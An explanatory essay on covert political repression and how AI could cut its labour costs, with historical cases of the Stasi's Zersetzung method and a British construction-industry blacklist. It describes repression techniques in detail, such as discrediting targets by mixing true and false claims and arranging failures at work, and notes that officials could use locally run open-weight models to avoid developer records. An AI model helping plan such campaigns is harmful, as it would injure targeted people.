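# How AI Could Scale Repression That Leaves No Visible Violence

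## What quiet repression is and why governments choose it

Quiet repression is covert pressure on a political target's mind, relationships, reputation or livelihood, without visible violence. Researchers also call it soft repression. A target is someone a government, or sometimes an employer, singles out for surveillance or pressure. Officials may spread a rumour about the target, arrange a failure at work, or set friends against one another. In *Specific challenges of researching stress in the context of quiet political repression*, Marheinecke, Winter and colleagues (2024) place it below the threshold of criminal prosecution, meaning that no one is charged or tried.

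In an invented example, a teacher in a provincial town writes an anonymous blog about how the mayor's family came to own the bus company. In March the school lets her contract lapse, and the head teacher blames falling enrolment. Over the summer two close friends stop answering her messages. Someone has told them she repeats private conversations, but they never mention this to her. In September the platform that hosts the blog suspends her account after a series of copyright complaints.

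Enrolment really has fallen, friendships do lapse, and platforms suspend people by mistake every day. If she tells a lawyer or a journalist that one office is behind all three losses, she will sound paranoid. She may also be wrong, since three ordinary misfortunes would look the same to her. Marheinecke and colleagues encountered this kind of self-doubt when recruiting people who had gone through covert repression in East Germany. More than thirty years later, many still distrusted their own perceptions and believed they had been the only ones to experience it.

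Imprisonment differs from quiet repression because it involves a cell, a date and usually a charge, and human-rights groups can count prisoners. Open censorship targets words more than their author, and readers can often see that a page has been removed. Ordinary surveillance only gathers information, but it becomes part of quiet repression once someone uses that information to cause harm. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026), a review of research on authoritarian rule, treats monitoring as supporting the other tools by helping officials decide whom to target and what to suppress.

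Surveillance alone can also silence people. In what is called the chilling effect, people give up lawful speech or activity because they fear that someone is watching or will punish them. For *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, Karpa surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023 and reminded some of them that the government can access their online activity. The reminder raised refusals to answer sensitive political questions by 3.3 percentage points on average. The rise was 6.1 points among people who follow foreign media and close to zero among everyone else. A chilling effect only occurs when people know or suspect that they could be watched or punished, whereas the teacher can lose her job without suspecting anything.

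*Zersetzung als moderne Repressionsmaßnahme* (Nussmann and Guski-Leinwand, 2023) reviews the main ways scholars classify repression. (Zersetzung, "decomposition", was the East German secret police's method of covertly disrupting a target's life and groups.) The most common scheme separates hard repression, meaning killing, arrest, torture and threats of violence, from soft repression, such as surveillance and limits on speech. The sociologist Jennifer Earl also classifies repression by whether outsiders can observe it and whether the state, a private body or a mixture carries it out. Quiet repression is at the least observable end of Earl's scale, and private bodies can practise it.

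Nussmann and Guski-Leinwand object to what the word "soft" suggests, because several soft measures used against one person at once can do grave harm. They propose rating intensity separately from method. They retell the case of a nurse in Nicaragua who had treated opposition supporters. State actors spied on her internet use, then flooded her social media with accusations and doctored photographs. She lost her job after a letter of complaint, became depressed, and came to see exile as the only way out. The case doesn't fit the definition neatly, because she also received death threats and much of the campaign was public, as attacks of this sort hide who is responsible more than they hide the attack itself.

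### Why rulers prefer covert methods

Any government that uses repression takes on practical burdens and political risks. *Domestic Digital Repression and Cyber Peace* lists logistics and money among the burdens, and more dissent later, punishment by voters, and sanctions from abroad among the risks. Covert methods reduce the political risks but probably increase the practical burdens, because ruining someone's life discreetly takes more work than arresting them.

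The history of torture suggests that foreign scrutiny leads governments to hide repression. In *Six Questions for Darius Rejali, Author of Torture and Democracy*, a 2008 Harper's interview, Rejali argued that authoritarian states turned to tortures that leave no marks as the human-rights movement grew after the Second World War. Their legitimacy and foreign aid depended on appearing to respect human rights, and few people believe a prisoner who has no scars. Quiet repression, such as letting a teacher's contract lapse, leaves the victim with even less evidence of abuse.

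Human-rights commitments may also have pushed governments towards quiet repression, though the best-known example is weaker evidence than it seems. East Germany signed the Helsinki Final Act, an international agreement that covered human rights, in August 1975. Nussmann and Guski-Leinwand report that soft methods increased afterwards, and they cite a jump in the number of secret informants between 1974 and 1975. But they also report that informant numbers had been rising since the mid-1960s and that psychological methods had been replacing physical ones since that decade, so Helsinki can at most have sped up a change already under way.

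Visible violence can also rally the people it is meant to frighten. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, cite a count of 46 crackdowns on unarmed protest between 1989 and 2011, each with more than 25 deaths. The killing set off further mobilisation at home in 30 percent of them, and members of the security forces defected in 17 percent. Most of the massacres did not backfire in these ways, but rulers still have reason to avoid them because a backlash can end the regime. In 1983, troops in the Philippines shot dead the opposition leader Benigno Aquino. President Ferdinand Marcos could not credibly disown the killing, and the protest movement that followed eventually split the army and brought him down.

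Some officials have explicitly rejected violence because of the trouble it caused other rulers. Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief under Peru's president Alberto Fujimori, turned down an aide's idea of threatening a television owner with death. "Remember why Pinochet had his problems," Montesinos said. "We will not be so clumsy." Instead, the government stripped the owner of his Peruvian citizenship, then applied its rules against foreign ownership of media to him.

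The citizenship ruling had a legal form, and Guriev and Treisman observe that job loss and the denial of housing, education or travel documents are even easier to present as nonpolitical. Rulers may also avoid killing for their own safety. Among the long-serving leaders of nondemocracies they studied, those with no recorded political killings had a 36 percent chance of exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office, compared with 86 percent for those with more than 10,000 killings a year. Guriev and Treisman make no causal claim, and the most violent rulers may have had more enemies to begin with.

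In *Disguised Repression*, Pan, Xu and Xu (2026) tested how charging a government critic with a nonpolitical offence affects public sympathy. In 2022 they had 1,065 people in China read about an unnamed critic who had been jailed for three years. Some participants read that the offence was spreading harmful information, and others that it was tax evasion or soliciting prostitutes. Those who read about a nonpolitical offence thought worse of the critic, found the arrest more reasonable and were less willing to express solidarity online. A jail term is not quiet repression, and people may respond differently when the critic is a colleague or friend rather than a stranger in a survey. But the experiment does isolate the effect of a nonpolitical cover story, which quiet repression also uses.

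Democracies have the same incentives. From the 1950s to the early 1970s, the FBI ran secret programmes called COINTELPRO against the Black civil rights movement, white hate groups and the left. Nussmann and Guski-Leinwand recount that FBI agents infiltrated groups, defamed people and destroyed personal relationships. They expect the temptation to use quiet repression to be strongest in states that want to look law-abiding.

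### The argument that manipulation has replaced terror

Guriev and Treisman generalize from cases like these. They argue that many modern autocrats, whom they call informational autocrats, stay in power by convincing most citizens that they are competent and public-spirited. Open violence would damage that image. An educated minority sees through the image, so the ruler buys off or quietly censors its members before they can inform everyone else. If the theory is right, the natural targets of covert pressure are the few people with both the knowledge and the audience to contradict the official story.

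Their evidence is a dataset of leaders who came to power after 1945 and ruled a nondemocracy for at least five years. There were more than ten political killings a year under 62 percent of the leaders who started in the 1980s, compared with 28 percent of those who started in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 percent in the 1970s group to 16 percent in the 2000s group. Better human-rights reporting should have pushed these figures up, which makes the fall more believable. The two later set out the argument at length in a book, *Spin Dictators*. In a review of the book, Alderman questions the accuracy of some of the data and the value of sorting rulers into two kinds, but accepts the trend.

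These figures measure a fall in violence, and we can't infer a rise in quiet repression from them. Most surveys of repression record only the hard forms, as Nussmann and Guski-Leinwand complain, so nobody has a comparable count of covert campaigns for any decade.

The more serious objection is that manipulation and force may go together. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, found that dictatorships which rely more on digital repression also rely more on torture and imprisonment. They interpret this as governments using the new tools to make the old ones more effective. A regime that can use software to identify precisely whom to arrest has more reason to make arrests. A theoretical model in *Propaganda and Repression in Diverse Societies* (2025) also suggests that manipulation and force go together, because persuasion in the model works better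 when opponents face harsher treatment.

Both findings could be true. Guriev and Treisman compare generations of rulers, while Frantz and colleagues examine which methods go together within regimes. Violence could have declined over the decades even if the regimes that use digital tools most also jail the most people. The second study also counts internet shutdowns and mass censorship as "digital repression", and neither is quiet. Still, its finding contradicts any simple account in which covert pressure replaces prison. Guriev has conceded this for one of the theory's main examples, writing for Project Syndicate that Vladimir Putin abandoned the manipulative model for fear and crude repression once the 2022 invasion of Ukraine went wrong.

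Governments seem to choose between quiet and open repression target by target. Pan and colleagues argue that a plausible nonpolitical charge takes time and effort to assemble, so officials save it for critics with large followings and use openly political charges on others. Quiet methods are also still backed by the threat of prison.

### The work involved, and what AI could do

Despite its appeal, covert pressure has probably been limited mainly by the labour it requires. Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate that East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens, and remark that most dictatorships could never build an operation of that size. The work involves five tasks: finding targets, profiling them, acting against them, concealing the act, and coordinating the people who do it.

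In the teacher's case, finding the target means noticing that the anonymous blog exists or working out who writes it. Profiling means learning when her contract ends, which friends she trusts and what else she depends on. The result is a dossier, a file of what is known about one person. Acting means having the word with the head teacher, spreading the rumour and sending the complaints to the platform. Concealing the act means making sure that each of these has an ordinary explanation and that none can be traced to the mayor's office.

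Quiet repression takes coordination, which is easy to overlook. Somebody has to instruct the people involved, keep their stories consistent and check whether the pressure is having any effect. Involving more people also makes the repression harder to hide, because any of them can later talk.

Several kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) are relevant to this work. Automated profiling, which uses software to infer a person's identity, views, contacts or weaknesses from data, is older than ChatGPT. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are newer AI systems that read and write text. Once developers have trained one on an enormous quantity of writing, a clerk with no technical skill can give it documents and ask in ordinary words for a summary, a translation, a list of the people mentioned or a draft letter.

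Most people use language models over the internet, on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can keep records of requests and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. They can then run the model on their own machines without the developer's permission, and the developer can't see how they use it.

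The question is which of the five tasks takes less labour with AI, and whether AI also makes the result harder to see. Work that takes less labour is not always better hidden. An official who has a company's model draft the rumour about the teacher involves one fewer colleague who could become a witness, but may leave a written copy of the order on the company's servers. If the official runs an open-weight model on the office's own computers, the only copy stays there.

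## East Germany's secret police and the method called Zersetzung

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was the country's secret police and ran most of its spying abroad. Citizens occupied the Stasi's district offices in December 1989, and a law of December 1991 opened the surviving files, so outsiders can read the plans for Zersetzung, its method of quiet repression, and compare them with what the targets remember.

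The main rules were in Directive 1/76, which the minister, Erich Mielke, issued in January 1976. The Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the ministry's records, publishes the German text with a glossary. Most of the directive is about investigating political suspects. One section covers Zersetzung, which officers might use against a suspect once the investigation had given them enough information.

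*Zersetzung*, Zeitzeugen Brandenburg's short history of the method, traces the word to military psychological warfare, where it meant wearing down the morale of enemy soldiers. The Nazi state also used the word in the name of a criminal offence, under which it prosecuted people who doubted Germany would win the war.

### From arrests to covert disruption

In its first decades, the Stasi rarely used Zersetzung and instead quickly arrested people it considered enemies. Zeitzeugen Brandenburg links the later turn to Zersetzung with East Germany's search for international recognition. After a treaty with West Germany in 1972, the country established diplomatic relations with many governments, joined the United Nations and signed the Helsinki agreement. Embassies and foreign press offices opened in East Berlin, so the Western press could easily report a political arrest there.

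The minister's remarks to senior officers are better evidence than timing alone, which is weak because psychological methods were already gaining ground in the 1960s. At a leadership seminar, Mielke (1975) described covert measures as a way to stop opponents inside the country when political reasons ruled out criminal law and other official steps. He said the measures should leave them unable to fight or function. He also wanted officers to use the measures more against groups of young people and artists.

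Directive 1/76 turned this into a rule. The first use it lists for Zersetzung is in cases where officers already have the evidence to prosecute a crime, but doing so would not suit the state politically. The writer Jürgen Fuchs, a target of the method, called it "quiet terror".

The Stasi still used prison, however. The directive also allowed Zersetzung alongside criminal proceedings, especially to break up groups, and preventively, to keep critical groups from having any effect. Some dissidents went through Zersetzung both before and after a prison term.

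### How officers opened a case

The directive required officers to carry out Zersetzung as part of an operational case (*Operativer Vorgang*), a registered investigation with its own file. According to *Stasi Guidelines on the Development and Management of “Operational Cases”* (Mielke, 1976), an English translation of the directive's opening pages, the main purpose of these cases was to stop "hostile-negative forces" before they could have any effect.

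To open a case, officers needed verified information that pointed to a crime, and they had to consider anything in the suspect's favour. They didn't need proof of every element of the crime, according to the directive's pages on this step in the Stasi-Mediathek. The threshold was also lower than it sounds because East German law criminalised "agitation hostile to the state" and the forming of hostile groups, and a democracy would protect much of what those offences covered.

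Officers also had to supply an initial profile of the suspect. It covered the person's attitude to the state, job and qualifications, contacts at home and abroad, and any departure from normal habits, as well as traits such as greed, talkativeness and careerism. Officially, officers recorded these traits because foreign intelligence services might exploit them, but the traits were just as useful to the Stasi.

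If officers had a leaflet or an anonymous letter but didn't know who wrote it, they could open a case against "unknown" and investigate everyone they thought capable of writing it. In East Germany in 1976, the mayor's office in the invented example would have needed an investigation like this just to learn who wrote the teacher's blog.

The head of a department or district administration, or a deputy, decided whether to open the case. That person received a formal resolution, an opening report with the aims of the case, and a first plan of operations. Cases against some suspects required further consent, according to a later part of the text in the Stasi-Mediathek. The head of counter-espionage had to consent to a case against an accredited foreign correspondent. A case against a member of parliament or a senior official required consent from Mielke, a deputy minister, or the head of the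 responsible main department or district administration.

### How they planned Zersetzung and who approved it

The plan of operations set out the aims of the case, the information still missing, and the informers who would gather it, each with a cover story. When several measures had to work together, officers drew up a more detailed plan. According to the Stasi-Mediathek excerpt on these combined operations, that plan had to include the timing of each step, instructions for each informer, and the officers responsible and their deadlines.

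Zersetzung needed its own plan. Officers analysed the investigation's findings, set a precise goal, and then prepared the measures. The head of the main department or district administration had to approve the plan. Under the approval rules, also in the Stasi-Mediathek, some plans needed a decision from Mielke or a deputy. These included plans against people and groups abroad, mostly in West Germany and West Berlin, and against anyone with an international reputation or a mass following.

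During the campaign, officers had to keep checking covertly whether it was working and record the results exactly. The paperwork gave the leadership control over a risky activity. It also left a written plan, approved by a senior officer, for a campaign the target was not supposed to notice.

Officers eventually had to close every operational case, and the directive listed Zersetzung as one way to do it. The Stasi-Mediathek page on closing a case lists it alongside a criminal investigation, recruiting the suspect as an informer, and using material from the case to compromise companies, institutions or state bodies in the West. Officers were supposed to choose whatever brought the most security benefit. For the ministry, ruining someone's reputation could therefore count as closing the case.

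Stasi officers could also use Zersetzung to divert suspicion from an informer they were withdrawing from a case, a purpose that had little to do with the target's politics. Members of a group might then spend months suspecting one another while the informer moved on to other work.

### The forms of disruption in the directive

The directive listed what it called proven forms of Zersetzung. The first was to systematically discredit a person by mixing true, checkable facts with false claims that were believable and impossible to disprove. Anyone who looked into such a story would find that part of it was correct and would be more likely to believe the rest. The second was to arrange failures at work and in social life to undermine the person's self-confidence.

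*Decomposition of personalities (Stasi term "Zersetzung")*, an English summary by Jena University Hospital, lists the remaining forms. One was shaking a person's convictions and creating doubt about their future. The others targeted groups by creating mistrust and rivalry among members, keeping them busy with the group's own problems, and keeping them physically apart. Officers could use informers, anonymous letters and calls, compromising photographs, rumours and official summonses.

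The instruction accompanying the list matters more than the list itself. It required officers to choose measures based on the results of the case so far, the openings they had found and the person's individuality. The Stasi's college taught "operational psychology" to the people who would design such measures. Zeitzeugen Brandenburg describes a woman who kept her flat very tidy and repeatedly came home to find one conspicuous thing out of place, for which she could find no rational explanation. The same intrusion might have gone unnoticed in a messier home, so somebody had to know her habits before choosing it.

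### Siegfried Reiprich and the rumour that he was an informer

Siegfried Reiprich was one of several people the Stasi investigated in Jena in an operational case named "Pegasus". The local Stasi office planned to spread a rumor that he was a Stasi informer. Few accusations did more damage among dissidents, because people stop confiding in someone they suspect, and that person soon notices.

In November 1976 the Stasi arrested several of the others and deliberately left Reiprich free. Officers did not even call him in for questioning. Interrogators told the prisoners, or hinted, that he had given evidence against them. The prisoners could see that Reiprich was the one the police had spared.

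The Stasi later deported the prisoners to the West without trial. Some of them sincerely believed the rumour about Reiprich and spread it there by discussing their suspicion publicly. According to Zeitzeugen Brandenburg, the rumour disappeared completely only when the Stasi files became available, about fifteen years after the arrests.

The measure took little effort compared with a trial. It needed one decision about whom to arrest and a few remarks by interrogators who were already questioning the prisoners. But it depended on an earlier investigation that had established who belonged to the circle and how its members trusted one another. It also depended on the power to arrest people, so even this very quiet attack relied on open repression.

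### A pastor in Pankow

A 1983 plan shows more of the work a campaign could involve. It targeted a peace group in Pankow, a district of Berlin, that met in the local church and needed the congregation's consent to continue. In a case named "Virus", officers chose to discredit the pastor, who was active in the group. Damaging her standing in the parish would threaten that consent without the need to ban the group.

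Officers tried to make people believe that the pastor was having an affair by circulating doctored photographs in the parish and the peace group. The photographs showed her partner as a deceived husband. They unsettled the congregation, and after four weeks the pastor reported the matter to the police as an offence by unknown persons.

Filing a complaint was reasonable, but it made her position worse. The Stasi instructed the police to summon her friends, relatives and even strangers for questioning. This spread the rumour to people who had never seen the photographs, and the police's involvement made it seem more credible. When she tried to withdraw the complaint, the police refused. They closed the investigation months later without a result.

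The Stasi also relied on numbers, sending many of its own staff to the group's public events, where they spoke up to steer and stifle the discussions. They aimed to make the evenings so dull that people looking for open debate would stay away.

### Wolfgang Templin and a campaign that failed

Stasi campaigns sometimes failed because the Stasi overdid them. Strangers began visiting Wolfgang Templin, a dissident who had been an informer in the 1970s, to buy or sell things. Each had placed a small ad and received a card, apparently from Templin, with the best offer. Private ads were important in an economy full of shortages, so the visitors were often furious to learn that the offer was false.

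Templin asked them for the cards and kept them. Later visitors were easier to calm because they could see from the growing pile that something strange was going on. Then he received notices of freight deliveries of live chicks, and detectives came to look into what they said was the scale of his business dealings. Templin told the West German magazine *Der Spiegel*, which published a report, and the Stasi stopped.

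The pastor and Reiprich had faced accusations they couldn't disprove, but Templin had a stack of physical evidence and dozens of strangers who could confirm his account. He also had access to a newspaper outside the Stasi's control, which many targets in smaller towns probably lacked.

### Arranged failure at work

The Stasi could interfere with careers because it had influence over employers. The directive told officers to draw on state bodies, businesses and social organisations in their cases. It suggested assigning members of a group to workplaces far apart, which would end their meetings without a ban. According to the glossary in the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi also worked with other authorities to tie people to particular jobs, bar them from their professions or call them up for military service.

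The secret police's declared purpose in arranging failures was to weaken the target's self-confidence. For this to work, the failure had to look deserved, or at least accidental. A person who knew the secret police had blocked their promotion might be angry or frightened, but would have no reason to doubt their own ability.

The method often failed to hide the state's involvement. Zeitzeugen Brandenburg reports that targets could recognise setbacks at work and hostile official decisions as repression fairly easily, but found attacks on their private lives much harder to explain. Setbacks at work were probably easier to recognise because the state controlled so much employment, so a dissident who lost a post had an obvious reason to suspect it. The cause would be less clear in a country where many private companies make their own hiring decisions.

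### The labour behind it

The Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees at its height and about 189,000 informers in 1989, or one informer for every 89 inhabitants according to the Stasi-Mediathek glossary. That ratio implies a population of nearly 17 million, so there was about one employee or informer for every 60 inhabitants, close to the one in 66 that Frantz and colleagues cite.

Most informers had nothing to do with Zersetzung. They mainly reported on moods, opinions and economic problems, and only rarely acted on particular individuals. In December 1988, only about 3,900 informers, or 2 percent, belonged to the category the Stasi used to work on suspected enemies or their contacts.

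Informers of this kind were hard to find, because a ministry can't quickly produce someone whom a wary dissident will treat as a friend. For an operational case, the directive gave preference to those who had supplied the original information or already had some contact with the suspect. They were supposed to win the suspect's trust, which the Stasi-Mediathek excerpt on introducing informers into a case describes as the way to get evidence.

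The leadership knew about this weakness. *Aktenlage* (Henke and Engelmann, 1995), in its introduction to a volume on the value of the files, draws on Helmut Müller-Enbergs's research into the rules for informers. Recruitment was often hardest where the regime needed informers most. Senior officers also complained constantly that the information they received was poor and that too many informers were members of the ruling party. Loyal party members were easy to recruit but unlikely to hear much from dissidents.

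Each informer also created desk work, because an officer had to evaluate the new information immediately after every meeting. The questions in the Stasi-Mediathek excerpt include whether anything needed urgent action, what might serve as evidence, what the informer should do next and whether anyone had broken secrecy. The answers shaped the informer's next instructions. Informers stayed with the Stasi for six to ten years on average.

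Machines helped with some of this work but did not obviously save labour. During the 1970s the department that controlled the mail introduced automatic letter openers, sealing machines and X-ray equipment. But its staff grew by 41.5 percent between 1979 and 1983, and in October 1989 it had 2,192 officers. The staff may have grown because opening letters faster left more of them for people to read and assess.

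### How many people the Stasi targeted

Nobody has a reliable count of the people Zersetzung harmed. In 2007 the official responsible for Stasi records in the state of Saxony estimated that it had done lasting harm to about 5,000. That figure is an informed guess, and it leaves out people who recovered and presumably many who never realised that anyone had interfered in their lives.

The historian Mike Dennis put the number of operational cases at between 4,500 and 5,000 a year from 1985 to 1988. This is similar to the Saxon figure only by coincidence, because the Saxon figure covers people harmed over the entire period. Many operational cases ended in prosecution, recruitment or nothing at all, and a single case could cover a whole group.

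Either way, the number is tiny compared with the size of the apparatus. Five thousand people would be about one East German in 3,400. Dennis's figures also imply that the Stasi had fewer specialised informers than operational cases, although it could use other informers too.

Limited labour probably helped keep the number of targets down, but it may not have been the only reason. Under the directive, officers had to weigh the effort of additional staff and methods against the results they could expect, and a limited number of senior people had to read and approve each plan. But the Stasi may also have seen few people as worth the effort. Most East Germans never joined an opposition group, and the threat of prison or a ruined career discouraged many who might have.

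The labour involved probably limited Zersetzung to the critics the Stasi considered most important. It could run a tailored campaign against a pastor with a peace group or a dissident with friends in the West. Someone who grumbled at work might get a mention in an informer's report, but would hardly justify months of planning by several officers. With the methods of 1976, watching a large population was far easier than designing a separate campaign against each critic.

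### What the files can't show

The Stasi kept records for its own use and wanted them to be accurate. Henke and Engelmann consider them better than other East German sources on subjects the regime found threatening, including opposition and public discontent. But they warn that officers interpreted events according to the ministry's purpose and ideology, and described their own work in terms of its rules. The distortion is greatest where officers analysed and judged, as they did when assessing whether a campaign had succeeded.

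The officers who ran a campaign also documented its results, and they had an incentive to report progress. If a file records that a group fell apart after a rumour, the rumour may have been the cause, but the members may also have quarrelled for reasons of their own, moved away or received permission to emigrate. The plan in the file proves that the Stasi meant to break up a marriage or a friendship, but not that the relationship would otherwise have lasted.

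The directive also does not show what officers usually did. Henke and Engelmann stress that practice departed from the rules, as it does in any bureaucracy. Some officers probably skipped steps, and others may have used measures they never wrote down.

The total of 189,000 informers includes people whose role historians still dispute. Bernd Schäfer, a contributor to Henke and Engelmann's volume, studied Catholic representatives who spoke to the Stasi on behalf of their bishops and with the bishops' knowledge. The Stasi registered them as informers anyway. Henke and Engelmann think Schäfer underestimates the intelligence purpose of these meetings, but they agree that historians shouldn't adopt the Stasi's labels without checking them.

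Stasi officers also destroyed many files as the regime collapsed in late 1989. A former target who finds no plan in the archive can't tell whether officers destroyed it or never wrote one.

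## The blacklist of British construction workers

Between 1993 and 2009, more than 40 construction firms or their divisions in Britain used the same blacklist, a list that employers share to deny people work, usually without their knowledge. The Consulting Association, a small office in the English town of Droitwich, kept the list. Unlike most East Germans, British construction workers applied to private firms that competed with one another, so a run of refusals could have been bad luck.

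Much of what outsiders know about the office comes from the Scottish Affairs Committee's *Blacklisting in Employment* (2013). For this interim report, the committee's MPs questioned Ian Kerr, who ran the office, and executives from three of the firms. They found Kerr candid but doubted that every witness had told the whole truth. Kerr died shortly after giving evidence.

### From the Economic League to the Consulting Association

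British industrialists founded the Economic League in 1919 to fight Bolshevism and defend free enterprise. Hemmings (2013) reports in *Every Man a Capitalist* that the League compiled records on union organisers, socialists and communists in the 1920s and 1930s, sometimes from police files. Companies later paid the League to vet job applicants.

Construction companies had their own section within the League, called the Services Group. Kerr told MPs that the companies wanted to protect themselves after a national building strike in the early 1970s. They paid an extra subscription and contributed to a separate file on workers they considered disruptive.

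Publicity led to the League's closure in 1993. According to the Hackney Gazette, undercover reporters for the television series *World in Action* posed as employers in 1987 and filmed one of the League's organisers speaking freely of "police collusion". A parliamentary inquiry followed. The League had its records destroyed, but the construction file survived.

That year a group of construction companies set up the Consulting Association to carry on the Services Group's work. They hired Kerr, who had worked for the League since 1969. Sir Robert McAlpine, one of the largest builders, lent £10,000 to buy the old file. Some members objected to the file because it contained political information that they would not have recorded themselves, and Kerr promised to edit it. He evidently left some of that information in, since the cards that investigators seized in 2009 still included a note that a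 man had attended a Communist Party meeting in 1981.

### What the cards said and who supplied them

The seized index covered 3,213 people, according to Personnel Today. Sheets in ring binders listed each person's name, trade, location and National Insurance number, which the British state uses to track a worker's contributions. The details were on cards filed alphabetically.

Most entries came from managers on building sites, who passed them on through a senior executive at their company. Kerr added names from newspapers and magazines, and regularly visited London's radical bookshops. Some union officials informed on workers too. Several cards record that the electricians' union had said "no" to a person, and one cites a local official of the same union who had called someone a militant.

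Ian Davidson, the MP who chaired the committee, published extracts from the cards with the names removed. Many are insults or unexplained verdicts, such as "bad all round" and "Do not touch!!" Others record lawful activity, including a petition about homelessness and someone's election as a safety representative. One card describes a competent electrician whom the informant did not recommend because of his union work.

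Some people had a card because of where they had worked or who their relatives were. One batch listed at least 500 people thought to have worked on an extension of London's Jubilee underground line, where there had been an industrial dispute. A note on one worker records that the office was still waiting to hear whether he had taken part in the dispute. Another card lists a man's address, date of birth, National Insurance number and trade, and otherwise only identifies him as somebody's son.

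Kerr's office also had trouble telling people apart. Someone wrote on one card that two people might be twins. Workers who suspected a blacklist sometimes changed their names or gave a different National Insurance number to get work, and the cards record some of these attempts.

### How a name check led to a refusal

A company that needed 20 workers might advertise and get 50 applications. Before the company chose, a clerk in its personnel department faxed the names and its reference number to Droitwich. Kerr's office compared the names with the index and usually phoned back to say "all clear".

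If a name matched, the clerk heard only that everyone except that person was clear. Kerr then phoned the company's main contact, normally a senior personnel executive, and read out the card. He made no recommendation, and the contact decided what to do. The office destroyed the lists of names at the end of each day.

The clerk who dealt with the applicant did not know what was on the card, so couldn't have revealed it. Subcontracting made the reason for a rejection even harder to trace. Skanska, one of the blacklist's heaviest users, mainly checked people its subcontractors were going to employ, so a worker could lose a job because of a decision made at a different company. Few people inside Skanska knew about the checks. Its finance department paid the invoices without question because the personnel director had signed them.

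One card shows how little even a well-connected applicant could learn. In August 2005 a firm turned a man down, and the next month he asked a friend, a project manager, to find out why. The friend told him that he had not passed the company's "security processing". The friend also vouched for him as one of the best workers and said he had worked there for six years through various subcontractors. The firm decided to "note and monitor" him. The man had learned about the security check, but apparently not that a shared file existed or what it said about him.

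### The price of a check

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data-protection law, put the price at £3,000 a year plus £2.20 for each name. Kerr remembered an initial subscription of £3,500 and said the charge per name had ranged from £1.00 to £2.20 over the years.

At the prices the ICO reported, a firm that checked 10,000 applicants in a year would pay £22,000 for the checks and £3,000 for the subscription, or £2.50 per applicant. A firm that checked only 100 would pay £32.20 per applicant, so the service suited large contractors best.

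The firms' actual spending was similar. Skanska and the companies it took over spent more than £200,000 between 1996 and 2009. Skanska estimated from invoices that this had paid for about 66,000 checks, or roughly £3 each. A strike or safety dispute could delay a large project and trigger penalty clauses, so a firm that believed it had avoided even one such dispute could easily justify the expense.

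### What the scheme needed

Zersetzung could occupy several Stasi officers for months on a single target, whereas Kerr ran the Consulting Association with a small staff. The blacklist took less work mostly because, once somebody had written a card, any member could act on it for years with a phone call. According to one card, seven companies declined to employ the same man between 2001 and 2008.

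Because companies shared the index, a worker who complained about asbestos on one site could be refused jobs by companies that had never met him. A single company's private notes would have harmed him only at that company. But the index could only be used to withhold work. Unlike the Stasi, Kerr had no means of breaking up a friendship or unsettling someone at home.

Kerr also had no power over employers, so the scheme depended on their willingness to use it. Some companies might overlook an old or minor entry against an applicant, but Kerr called the Balfour Beatty companies "particularly hard-nosed". Employers had little reason to worry about mistakes, because a firm with 50 applicants for 20 jobs lost almost nothing by rejecting a good worker over a false rumour.

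Applicants did not know the cards existed, so they could not complain about the scheme or correct what was written about them. The Scottish Affairs Committee considered much of it gossip. Frequent job changes probably also helped hide the scheme, because building workers move from contract to contract and one more refusal would not look strange.

The office did all this with paper, a telephone and a fax machine. Better technology could have helped it decide whether two records described the same person and find more people to list. It could not have saved employers much on the checks themselves, which cost £2.20 a name.

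### The 2009 raid and the years of silence

The ICO learned of the Consulting Association from a *Guardian* article in June 2008. It traced the office to Droitwich, obtained a search warrant and raided the premises in February 2009. Investigators took the card index but left behind 90 to 95 percent of the papers, because their warrant covered only a blacklist of construction workers. Kerr confirmed that the remaining material had included files on environmental activists, which were later destroyed. The MPs thought the ICO should have been more curious.

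Most people on the list still heard nothing. The ICO announced what it had found and waited for workers to get in touch. About 2,400 people phoned, 620 of them followed up in writing, and the ICO matched 198 to the files, or 6 percent of the people on the index. The ICO said that many records were old or incomplete, and it saw little use in writing to addresses that might be out of date. But its approach could only reach workers who already suspected something, not those who blamed the refusals on bad luck.

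The ICO changed course in 2013. It matched the National Insurance numbers in the files with government records to find current addresses, then wrote to the people it could trace. The letter from the ICO's head of customer contact (Arnold, 2013) is dated November, more than four and a half years after the raid. It warned recipients that the ICO still couldn't be sure the information was about them.

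### Penalties and compensation

In July 2009 a court fined Kerr £5,000 for a data-protection offence, and Sir Robert McAlpine paid the fine for him. It was a fifth of what the firm in the example above would have paid for one year of checks. The ICO ordered 14 companies to stop using the list but took no further action against them. Britain did not specifically ban blacklists of trade unionists until 2010.

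Workers who sued had difficulty holding anyone responsible. Dave Smith, an engineer who had raised safety problems on building sites, had a 36-page file. He took the contractor Carillion to an employment tribunal, which accepted that he had been blacklisted. But he lost because he had worked through a subcontractor, and the tribunal held that Carillion was not legally his employer.

A group claim that began in the High Court in 2012 was more successful. In July 2014 eight large contractors opened a compensation scheme with payments of £4,000 to £100,000, which union leaders rejected as inadequate. The contractors accepted responsibility for defamation in October 2015, and in spring 2016 they settled with the remaining claimants before trial.

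Designing Buildings' *Blacklisting*, an industry reference page, gives two figures for the settlements. The first is more than £10 million for 256 workers, which probably covers only the claimants whom the union Unite represented. The second is a broader estimate of 771 recipients with an average award of £65,000, or about £50 million in compensation. The page puts the total cost, including legal fees, at up to £75 million. If the broader estimate is right, roughly a quarter of the people on the index had received an award.

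In May 2019, 53 more workers received over £1.9 million in another settlement. Unite had wanted to bring Cullum McAlpine, a director of the family firm and the Consulting Association's first chairman, to court, but acknowledged that this had proved impossible.

### The companies' defence

Firms used the cards to decide whom to turn away, though a match did not automatically exclude anyone. One card records that a company employed a man described as "rough and hard but handleable". Kerr and some of the companies argued that the list was therefore not a blacklist, which the Scottish Affairs Committee dismissed as "evasive wordplay".

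Balfour Beatty said in its defence that unlawful acts on its sites had caused huge disruption and that it had used the checks to prevent more. A few entries fit this account, such as one about a violent picket, but many others concern union office, political opinions or safety complaints. The company also told MPs that it regretted using the service, though the MPs suspected it mainly regretted being caught.

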